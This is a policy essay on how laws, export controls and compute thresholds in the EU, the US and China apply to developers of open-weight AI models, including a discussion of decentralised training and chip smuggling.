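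FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

If she trains all 13 billion weights on 100 million tokens of legal documents, she uses 6 × 13 billion × 100 million, or about 7.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, roughly one twenty-thousandth of the threshold. The same home graphics card could do the arithmetic in 22 hours. To become a provider, she would have to train on about two trillion tokens, which would take the card almost 50 years.

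Developers often keep the original model's training compute secret. According to Mondaq's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General Purpose AI Models*, the threshold is then a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original model poses systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP if it does not. Her card would take more than 1,000 years to reach the first threshold. Even a company that exceeded the threshold would normally have to document only its own changes and the new training data.

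Volunteers are therefore almost completely free of the Act's duties for model providers, which suits people who adapt models for harmless purposes. But the rule is based on computing power, not on what the modification does. Someone could remove a model's refusals, or train it further on hacking, and stay far below the threshold. The Act's other rules could still apply to a product built with the modified model.

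A small company can also become a provider without training a model. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, if a developer has explicitly excluded the EU, a company that puts the model into a European product becomes the provider instead. Meta's terms for Llama 4 denied Europeans the rights to its multimodal models. An American start-up that built one of these models into an app for Europe could therefore have to summarise training data it has never seen.

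### American states

California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million to train, so no hobbyist could have made one. It still alarmed open developers because it would have placed duties on the companies whose models they used.

The bill would have required the developer of a covered model to take reasonable care that neither the model nor modified versions of it posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similarly severe harm. Someone who modified the model would have taken over this responsibility only after spending more than $10 million on the work. Meta might therefore have been responsible for a stranger's cheaper modifications to a future Llama model. The bill also required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Amendments limited this requirement to copies the developer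 controlled, but many critics still expected fear of lawsuits to stop companies from publishing weights.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it selected models by size and cost, although a smaller, specialised model could be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. Open developers had campaigned for the veto, but he did not base it on harm to them.

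A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which relies on disclosure. It keeps the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold and puts its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report on each new frontier model when they release it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Open models are not exempt, but the law does not require a shutdown switch or make developers liable for other people's modifications.

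New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, went through a similar change. The legislature's version would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought the act close to SB 53, with the same revenue threshold but only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 also targets large frontier developers.

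These laws put little burden on open developers and should hardly slow anyone. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro with about a tenth of the computing power at which California's law begins to apply. Meta or Google would have to report on an open model above that threshold, but could still release the model the same day.

### China regulates the service

China's main rules, the Interim Measures for generative AI services, took effect in August 2023 and apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A company whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm, and is responsible for illegal content. The measures don't cover a company that develops a model without offering it to the Chinese public.

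Uploading weights for foreigners does not by itself trigger these rules. But most leading Chinese developers also run chatbots in China, so they need approval for the service even if they give the model away. The security assessment mainly checks for banned content. Özcan and colleagues found in 2025 that the measures covered open and closed models alike but put less emphasis on testing for unexpected capabilities.

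A Chinese developer could therefore spend weeks making sure its chatbot avoids forbidden political subjects without having to test whether the published weights could help a foreigner break into a hospital's computers. The government could change this by requiring such a test before it permits publication.

### Duties an open developer cannot carry out

Open and closed developers are equally able to meet some duties, such as testing a model before release, describing its training data and publishing a safety plan. Difficulties arise with duties that apply after release.

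A closed developer can meet a duty to monitor misuse because its model runs on its own servers, but an open developer cannot see what happens on other people's machines. It can report an incident it reads about in the news, but may never learn of most others. A duty to prevent theft of the weights also loses its purpose once anyone may download them.

Withdrawing an open model is harder still. The AI Act lets the Commission require a developer to withdraw or recall a dangerous model, but an open developer can only stop further downloads and can't recall the copies people already have. A law that made developers guarantee that every copy could be switched off would in effect ban publishing weights, even if it never mentioned open models.

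The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, partly allows for the difficulty of monitoring open models. According to Özcan and colleagues, it encourages developers of these models to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to the people who will build on them.

Open developers can reasonably object to a duty they cannot meet. But if the law excuses them from it and adds nothing in its place, it regulates most lightly the releases that are hardest to undo. It would be fairer to require less monitoring after release in exchange for more demanding tests beforehand, including tests of what the model can do once someone has removed its refusals. That would slow an open release more than a closed one, which is justified because an open release is harder to undo.

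### Washington from June to December

The American government spent the second half of 2026 arguing about whether to test, restrict or encourage open models. President Trump's executive order of 2 June set up voluntary reviews. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reports that the order allowed the government access to certain models within 30 days before their release. Soon afterwards, however, export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw two models.

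On 4 June two members of Congress, a Republican and a Democrat, published a draft bill that would bar states for three years from regulating how companies build AI. In exchange, the largest developers would need safety plans and an independent audit every six months, and would face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that these duties would apply only to companies that have trained the most powerful models and earn more than $500 million a year. Most small open developers would therefore escape both state and federal rules on development.

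Moonshot's announcement of Kimi K3 in July turned attention to China. According to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which relays reporting by Axios, officials were considering measures short of an outright ban, including procurement restrictions, regulatory pressure and cybersecurity warnings, to discourage American companies from using Chinese models. The previous year the Commerce Department had examined putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which would have effectively blocked Americans from using their technology without a licence.

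Technology companies responded on 24 July with a letter, published by Microsoft as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories ask policymakers to help start-ups and researchers get computing power, pay for shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid premature restrictions on open models. They defend ordinary distillation as a long-established way of building on other people's work, but accept targeted action against unlawful copying. They concede that nobody can control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. They argue that banning open weights would still be the wrong response, partly because closed models can also fail or be hacked, and because relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

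More than 200 organisations eventually signed, including chip makers, investors, hosting companies and EleutherAI. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that Google and OpenAI signed after first abstaining, but Anthropic did not. Critics, including White House adviser David Sacks, accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business. Many signatories had commercial interests too. Nvidia sells more chips if many companies run models, and hosting companies need models to host.

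Amodei replied on 27 July that he had never wanted a ban. He asked for tighter controls on chips and industrial-scale distillation, and for mandatory tests of cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Weaker models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He argued that tests, rather than assumptions, should settle whether open models are riskier. The tests would have to be global to work, and he said in a statement published by Anthropic that he hoped China might agree to them to help prevent biological weapons.

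On 4 August the White House showed companies a framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models. Three people familiar with the policy said it left out open-weight models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). The administration had no plans to publish the framework, according to *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026).

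The exemption made some sense at the time, since the strongest American models were closed and a voluntary American process could not make Moonshot submit anything. Xinhua reports that officials might still require exempt open models to undergo review later if their capabilities jumped. But an American company could publish its weights first, and the review would then come too late.

Congress was more interested in promoting American open models. The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which advanced there in early September, would promote American models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Global Times' *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, a Chinese state-media editorial, called this a double standard. Hedlin (2026) argued in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models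 is Key to Global AI Safety* that the government should support safer American open models as a national priority, because otherwise China would control what the rest of the world builds on.

### Making companies disclose what they use

In November, officials discussed requiring American companies to state on their websites that they use Chinese models. A Reuters report in the Hindustan Times described this as a way to discourage such use without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea had much support. A US government website had been using an Alibaba model to search proposed regulations.

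A congressional report published that month examined why companies choose these models. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, notes that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token, and that Anysphere built its own programming model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Airbnb told the investigators that closed models offered limited flexibility. Uren finds the report vague about security risks. DoorDash, one of the companies in the report, already treated the models' outputs as untrusted and checked the files before loading them.

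A disclosure rule would put the burden on users. Airbnb says it runs its Chinese models through American providers, so Alibaba may earn little or nothing from that use. Airbnb would therefore lose more than Alibaba if it were embarrassed into switching. Like the ban on use that officials considered in July, a disclosure rule would do very little to slow AI.

On 24 November a White House official told Reuters that the administration's policy had long been "strong support" for open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*. The administration was meanwhile restricting Chinese companies' access to foreign data centres. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that officials issued guidance on the restrictions on 1 December.

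Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have signed a voluntary AI accord. On 3 December they agreed to have an internal team and an external auditor monitoring model safety by the end of the month, and minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January. The White House statement, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports it, contains no special terms for open models. Meta and Nvidia both publish weights, so auditors could in principle examine an open model before its release, a check that the August framework does not require.

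### When an exemption changes a company's mind

Exempting open models from a costly rule gives companies a reason to publish their models. In *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) worked out when that reason would be strong enough. In their model, one company has a general-purpose AI model and chooses how open to make it, on a scale from 0 to 1. A second company fine-tunes it for a particular job, and the two share the revenue. The regulator sets a minimum level of openness, θ, and a penalty, p, for falling short. The penalty can represent the cost of duties that open models are exempt from.

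Opening a model costs the first company licence fees and the work of documenting and releasing it safely. The company gains some reputation and no longer has to pay for all the hosting. It will open the model just enough to qualify if the penalty is greater than:

θ × (δα₁ + α₀ − εα₁ − cα₁)

Here α₀ is the model's performance before fine-tuning, and α₁ is its performance afterwards, which also determines the revenue. The company receives a share δ of the revenue from a closed model or a gain in reputation ε from an open one, and c is the cost of hosting.

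Suppose, as a made-up example, that α₀ and α₁ are both 1, δ is 0.5, ε is 0.1 and *c* is 0.05. The penalty must then exceed 1.35 × θ. The table shows the company's profit from each choice.

| Minimum openness (θ) | Penalty (p) | Profit if closed | Profit if open enough to qualify | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.18 | Stays closed and pays |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.18 | Opens the model |
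| 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.15 | −0.09 | Releases nothing |

The first rule costs the company money without making the model more open, and the third keeps the model off the market. The example holds the revenue split fixed, but in the paper the companies negotiate it, and the rules affect what they agree to.

Qiu and colleagues found that when the original model is weak, a good rule can benefit both its developer and the company that fine-tunes it, because fine-tuning can then improve the model a lot. When the original is strong, its developer earns a lot by keeping it closed, and a rule can at most shift money from the developer to the companies that fine-tune.

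Europe's exemption for open models saves a developer some documentation and a representative's fee, which is unlikely to persuade anyone to give away a valuable model, and the strongest models don't qualify for it. A company also wouldn't give up billions in sales to avoid a voluntary American test. But a mandatory wait of several months before release would be a much larger burden. If lawmakers exempted open models from it, some companies might publish weights they would otherwise have kept private, and a rule meant to slow AI could spread it faster.

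The paper treats openness as a benefit and leaves out safety risks, as its authors acknowledge. It also considers only one developer, so it cannot show how a company would respond to a rival that releases a similar model for free.

### Rules that favour large companies

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, opposed slowing AI development by law in his 2023 essay on the "Age of Dislightenment", arguing that it would concentrate power. He reasons that a general-purpose model, like a computer, has so many uses that no developer can guarantee nobody will misuse it. A law that required such a guarantee would in practice keep the weights from the public, while governments, a few large companies and perhaps anyone who stole them would still have them. If AI turned out to be as powerful as the law's supporters feared, everyone else would have no comparable tool with which to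 resist.

The July letter makes a more commercial version of the argument, that a small number of closed models would weaken competition and leave critical technology with a few suppliers. Fixed compliance costs could have that effect even if nobody intended it. A required $5 million evaluation would use up 1% of a company's annual revenue if that revenue were $500 million, but half of it if it were $10 million.

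GDPR offers some evidence. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that after it took effect, websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15% for visitors from the EU. Concentration among those suppliers rose by 17%, largely because Google and Facebook gained share. Most of the change had faded by the end of 2018, though it lasted longer in advertising.

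Hobbyists already can't afford the chips to pretrain frontier models, so they lose nothing directly when the law makes pretraining harder. They lose out later if companies then publish fewer or weaker models for them to adapt.

How much a slowdown would concentrate power also depends on whether it delays releases or training. If companies delay releases but keep training, they can use stronger models internally while everyone else waits, which is close to what Howard feared. If they slow training, they give up some of that advantage. Public access would matter less to the balance of power if independent evaluators could see what companies were doing with unreleased models.

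### Exempting small developers and testing capable models

Lawmakers can avoid burdening small companies by exempting them, as California does with its $500 million revenue threshold. This addresses the complaint about fixed costs, but a model's danger does not depend on its developer's revenue. A start-up with rich investors could train a very capable model before it had sold anything, and a company could publish a model because it did not plan to charge for it. A wider exemption leaves more developers outside the rules, and such outsiders are said to make slowing down futile.

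A capability threshold fits the risk better. A small specialised model that could help someone make a virus more dangerous would need testing, while a large one that mostly wrote advertisements might not. But nobody knows which side of the threshold a model is on until someone tests it. A regulator could use computing power to decide which models need a cheap initial test, and require expensive tests only if the first one found signs of danger. Public testers such as CAISI could test start-ups' models for free, which would remove much of large companies' advantage.

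The Manhattan Institute proposes a trade to keep the benefits of openness. The leading companies want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations. A regular supply of older or smaller models would help people who now depend on Chinese releases. It would also give foreign developers models to distil, so the schedule would have to balance competition against the companies' lead.

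Amodei's equal testing is simple, but it would affect open and closed developers differently. Fable 5 could pass partly because Anthropic runs a classifier that blocks dangerous requests. If Anthropic published the weights, anyone could run the model without the classifier, so an accurate test of the open version would have to exclude it. Two models with identical abilities could therefore get opposite results. The most capable models might have to stay closed unless safeguards that survive retraining improve a good deal.

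Howard would see that as confirming his fears. Someone more worried about misuse would answer that the test had correctly identified a model that nobody should publish yet. They could still agree on where to set the threshold, since nearly everything volunteers make today would fall far below one set for the most dangerous capabilities.

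## Can control of computing power reach developers whom boards and laws miss?

An open-weight developer in Beijing can ignore American ethics boards and most American laws, but it cannot train a leading model without thousands of chips. A government that controls the chip supply can therefore limit developers outside its legal authority.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives four reasons why computing power is a promising point of control. Large training runs are easy to detect because they take place in data centres that use a lot of electricity. Suppliers can withhold chips, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are much harder to keep from people. Regulators can measure computing power. And a few companies dominate several steps of chip production. The Dutch company ASML, for example, is the only maker of the machines that print the finest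 circuits.

If an Nvidia H100 sustains 400 trillion operations a second during training, about 2,800 of them could train DeepSeek's V4-Pro in 100 days, going by Epoch's estimate of its training compute. Training GPT-5 in the same time would take about 19,000, by Epoch's more speculative estimate. The 2,800 chips for V4-Pro would fit in 350 servers, few enough for a smuggling network or one data centre abroad to supply.

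### How governments control compute

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, though it has not always tightened the rules. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security began to consider licences for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case, according to its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). IFP estimated in *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) that this could allow exports of up to a million chips. By late November Nvidia had stopped selling the H200 to China.

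Congress may soon restrict chip sales further. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of Blackwell chips, one generation newer than the H200, for at least 18 months. The Match Act would restrict chipmaking equipment, and the Chip Security Act would require exporters to use a way to detect smuggling.

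That could be inspections, statements by the companies that hold the chips, or signals from the chips. One way to use such signals is to time how quickly a chip answers a trusted server. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of it, and cannot be in China. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said in an interview that Nvidia's staff had told him, "yeah, of course we can do this" (relayed in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). In December Nvidia announced that companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to use its tracking software.

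Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the bill would accept periodic inspections without requiring them to be a surprise, so a smuggler could move chips back before the inspectors arrived. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but nuclear inspectors use short-notice visits to prevent this kind of evasion. Tracking also shows only where a chip is, not who is renting it or what they are training.

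Cloud providers, which rent out computing power, could check who uses it and for what. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that they verify the identity of foreign customers who train large models and report what those customers do. An executive order by President Biden had already required companies to report their own training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

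The table shows how far each measure could reach a Chinese company that publishes its weights and a volunteer who adapts models at home.

| Measure | Chinese open-weight company | Volunteer at home |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls on chips | Limits what it can buy, though some chips get through | Almost no effect |
| Limits on renting chips abroad | Affects large rentals | No effect |
| Chip tracking | Makes smuggling of new chips harder | No effect |
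| Identity checks by cloud providers | Works if the company rents and cannot hide behind an intermediary | Affects only someone who rents a lot of computing power |
| Reporting of large training runs | Works if China requires it or a foreign cloud provider reports the run | No effect |

The American measures depend on where a developer is based, not on whether it publishes its weights, so France's Mistral can buy Nvidia's best chips if it can afford them. The United States designed these measures to stay ahead of China, so they do nothing to slow the American companies that use the most compute.

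### Smuggled and rented chips

Some chips reach China illegally. HeadTopics' *Chinese AI Firms Seek Overseas Nvidia Capacity* reports that a Chinese university with close ties to the military bought H200s in October 2026, although it was on an American export blacklist. Traders were also stockpiling chips in case Washington cracked down.

Chinese companies could rent restricted AI chips more easily than they could buy them. From 2023 American rules barred sales to these companies through third countries, but did not expressly forbid a data centre in Malaysia from buying the same chips and renting them out. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Southeast Asian countries became some of the largest importers of American AI chips. Chinese customers also used American cloud providers. In 2024 an institute of one Chinese university sought to rent 500 servers with eight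 restricted Nvidia A100s each, or 4,000 chips in total, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese entities use restricted GPUs on Amazon and Microsoft cloud services*.

Kimi K3 may be the most important product of this gap. In CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Chris McGuire says the White House accused Moonshot of training K3 on banned American chips in Thailand and of distilling American models. If that is right, the best open-weight model of the summer was trained on chips that the controls failed to block, so it is poor evidence that Chinese developers can manage without American chips.

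BIS tried to close the gap on 19 November 2026 with a rule on remote access to advanced chips. Suppliers now need a licence to send these chips to any data centre in the world that gives companies from China and certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is equivalent to about 750 H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule can also apply to chips a data centre installed years ago if it starts renting them to Chinese companies, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

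An exporter must be able to show how a foreign data centre verifies its customers' identity and ownership. If the data centre's operator will not disclose this, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of the forbidden use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Linked sites count as one data centre, so a company cannot avoid the rule by splitting a training run across several buildings.

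A Chinese company can still do a lot of computing while staying below the limit. On the same assumption about speed, 750 H100s could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days, a little over a quarter of what was needed to train V4-Pro. Training V4-Pro on them would take about a year. The limit therefore hinders pretraining the largest models much more than it hinders experiments or fine-tuning.

The rule may also face legal challenges. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise that export rules did not cover providing computing capacity as a service. BIS had also backed a separate bill, apparently because it thought it needed new authority. If Congress passes the AI Overwatch Act, that act's provisions on remote access could settle the question.

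### Have the controls slowed Chinese AI?

Chinese companies have much less compute than American ones, but the controls are only partly responsible. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* tentatively estimates that the controls make compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies, and cites reports that these companies spent around a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025. These figures imply that American companies bought about 6.4 times as much compute that year, and would still have bought about four times as much at equal prices.

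IFP estimates that a sixteenfold compute advantage is worth 13 months, so losing a factor of 1.6 to higher prices would set Chinese companies back by roughly two months. The effect is larger if the controls also stop companies from spending money they have. If Chinese companies would have had four times as much compute without controls, the controls set them back by about 6.5 months. But many of them are short of money. Chan told Congress that limited capital, as well as export controls, restricts Chinese start-ups, and 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

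RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that the controls substantially slowed China despite poor enforcement, and that they affect a whole industry more than any single training run. The second point explains how DeepSeek and Moonshot could build strong models under the controls. A company can concentrate its best chips on one run, but it and all its competitors also need chips to try out ideas and serve customers.

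Events in the autumn of 2026 support RAND's view. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Zhipu's delays came after BIS restricted rentals, which left data centres elsewhere in Asia with spare computing power. Chinese companies would hardly have rented so much abroad if they could have got enough at home.

The opposing argument is that a shortage of chips has made Chinese developers more efficient and given them a reason to build their own. AI Under Heaven says Chinese laboratories lead the world in research on efficient models. Its example is DeepSeek's Multi-head Latent Attention, which compresses the record of earlier text that a model keeps in memory while it writes. The shortage probably encouraged such work, but efficient models are useful even when chips are plentiful. The same article quotes a former ByteDance researcher as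 saying that the shortage also led some laboratories to distil Claude.

When Chinese developers publish their efficient methods, everyone else can use them. Controls that spur efficiency could therefore help small open developers who are allowed to buy chips but lack the money.

Chinese chipmakers have gained customers. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports that Huawei expected about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion the year before. DeepSeek is adapting its software to run on Huawei's chips. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* warned that broad American controls could lead other countries to adopt a rival set of chips and software, and make China the leader of open-source AI. It was discussing a January 2025 rule that the government never enforced and has now rescinded. The rule would also have controlled exports of model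 weights, but only for closed models.

Huawei is still a long way from replacing Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because it cannot get enough high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the chip. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculated that the share would fall to 2% in 2027 even if Huawei made four million chips that year. Price is less of an obstacle, since Huawei's Ascend 910B had a third of the computing performance of Nvidia's H100 at a third of the price, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*.

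The controls have probably slowed Chinese developers by some months, and gains in efficiency have offset only part of that delay. The bigger risk for the United States is that Washington will have less control over Chinese AI than it does now if Huawei eventually makes enough good chips.

### How a fixed threshold ages

Laws and reporting rules often apply only to models trained with more than a certain number of FLOP, as California's does at 10²⁶. Better training methods let later developers reach the same capability with less compute, so a model that falls under the law today may have an unregulated equal in a few years. The time this takes is:

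years = ln(C ÷ T) ÷ ln(r)

C is the compute a capability needs now, T is the compute later developers will need for it, and r is the factor by which that requirement falls each year. The table starts with a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time until it needs 10²⁵ FLOP | Compute needed after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 3.9 years | 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
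| Threefold | 2.1 years | 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Sixfold | 1.3 years | 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP |

Anson Ho and colleagues, several of them at Epoch, estimated in 2024 that the compute language models needed to reach a given performance had halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold reduction each year. Their range of 14 to five months corresponds to yearly reductions of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold, so a sixfold reduction is slightly above their range. But their data ended in 2023, before companies began to rely heavily on reinforcement learning, and the rate may have changed since.

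Comparing two open models gives a rough check. DeepSeek's V4-Pro used about a quarter of the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B, which came out almost two years earlier, so compute fell a little more than twofold per year. V4-Pro is also the stronger model, so the compute needed to match Llama's performance fell faster than that, although some of the improvement may have come from distillation.

A regulator could lower the threshold every year to keep covering the same capability, but it would then have to supervise more and smaller developers. At 100 trillion operations a second, a home graphics card performs about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP in a year. If the compute needed for a given capability kept falling threefold a year, that card could do a year-long training run for a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today in a little over nine years, or in about six if it fell sixfold. Nobody knows whether the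 trend can continue that far, and a model that small might never do some things that a large one can.

Regulating only the leading companies would instead require raising the threshold, because compute for frontier training has recently grown about fivefold a year. A threshold that started at 10²⁶ would reach 2.5 × 10²⁷ after two years. One that fell to a third of its level each year, to keep covering the original capability, would be about 1.1 × 10²⁵ by then, more than 200 times lower, so a single threshold cannot serve both purposes.

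BIS's limit on rented chips also becomes less effective as training methods improve. If methods improve threefold a year, then by late 2028 the same 750 H100s could train a model in 100 days that would take about 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train today, more than twice what V4-Pro took.

### Training over the internet

Controls on large data centres would matter less if developers no longer needed such centres. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes a large company that spreads a training run across its own sites from a community that pools computers over the internet. The company's sites are still large and easy to find, but the community's computers may be in thousands of homes and small offices.

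The main difficulty is communication, because chips in ordinary training constantly exchange updates to the model's weights, and home internet connections are far too slow to carry them. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that it would take about 5,000 years to train a model the size of DeepSeek's V3 this way over connections with a typical upload speed of 60 megabits a second.

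Developers get round this by communicating less. In the DiLoCo method, each participant trains a separate copy of the model for up to 500 steps before the results are combined. Participants can also round the numbers they send, or send only the most important ones. When the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with ten billion weights, participants repeatedly worked alone for about 38 minutes and then spent seven minutes exchanging updates.

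Training is less effective when participants combine their results less often, and the loss grows with the number of participants. Going from one participant to eight reduces performance as much as cutting the compute by a third. Epoch estimates by simple extrapolation that 10,000 participants would need about six times as much compute as a single data centre to get the same result.

INTELLECT-1 took about 6 × 10²² FLOP. At the end of 2025, the largest completed pretraining runs of this kind had used up to ten times as much, or roughly a thousandth of the compute used for the largest frontier models. Covenant AI was then training a larger model, with 72 billion weights, over the internet. If it used a trillion tokens, as INTELLECT-1 did, the run would take about 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP. That is less than a twentieth of V4-Pro's compute and about 1/150 of GPT-5's.

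Projects that train models over the internet have grown about twentyfold a year since 2020. Epoch AI calculates that if they and frontier runs kept growing at their recent rates, the internet projects would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch doubts that they will, because somebody has to supply the computers. It thinks today's networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold.

The lower figure comes from Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins for medical research. At its peak it could have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, which is more than V4-Pro took and above the threshold in the EU's AI Act. If poor communication between the volunteers' computers reduced the useful compute by a factor of six, it would be only about a third of V4-Pro's. Volunteers would also need a reason to take part as good as medical research. The higher figure comes from Bitcoin, whose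 miners own equipment worth about $30 billion. An AI network with equipment worth that much could train a frontier model, but miners expect payment, and it is unclear who would pay as much for a model that anyone could download.

Training over the internet therefore seems unlikely to reach the frontier this decade, but it could produce better open models that trail the frontier by some years. A government could still act against the companies that organise it, such as Prime Intellect, Nous Research and Pluralis Research. It would have much more trouble stopping an anonymous project whose participants lived in dozens of countries.

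Reinforcement learning is easier than pretraining to spread across many computers, because each can work on different problems with little communication. For INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines to generate attempts and further train an existing model from Alibaba's Qwen team. This is still far from what Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, but it is a more promising route for small developers than training a model from scratch.

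### Fine-tuning and use

Compute controls hardly affect someone who adapts a published model. The programmer in Lyon who fine-tuned OLMo 2 on legal documents needed one home graphics card for 22 hours. No export control or reporting rule aimed at data centres could detect her unless it also covered millions of people who use the same cards to play games.

Running a large model takes more equipment, but much less than training it. A foreign data centre could rent 750 H100s to Chinese customers without exceeding BIS's limit. Those chips could run 23 copies of Kimi K3, at 32 chips a copy, and each copy can answer many people at once. An attacker who wants help breaking into a company's network needs only a small part of one copy's capacity.

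A company that wanted to run huge numbers of copies of a model as AI researchers would need far more chips than an ordinary user, even if it got the model free. Ten thousand copies of K3 would need 320,000 H100s, which is slightly more computing power than Anthropic's New Carlisle data centre had in late 2025.
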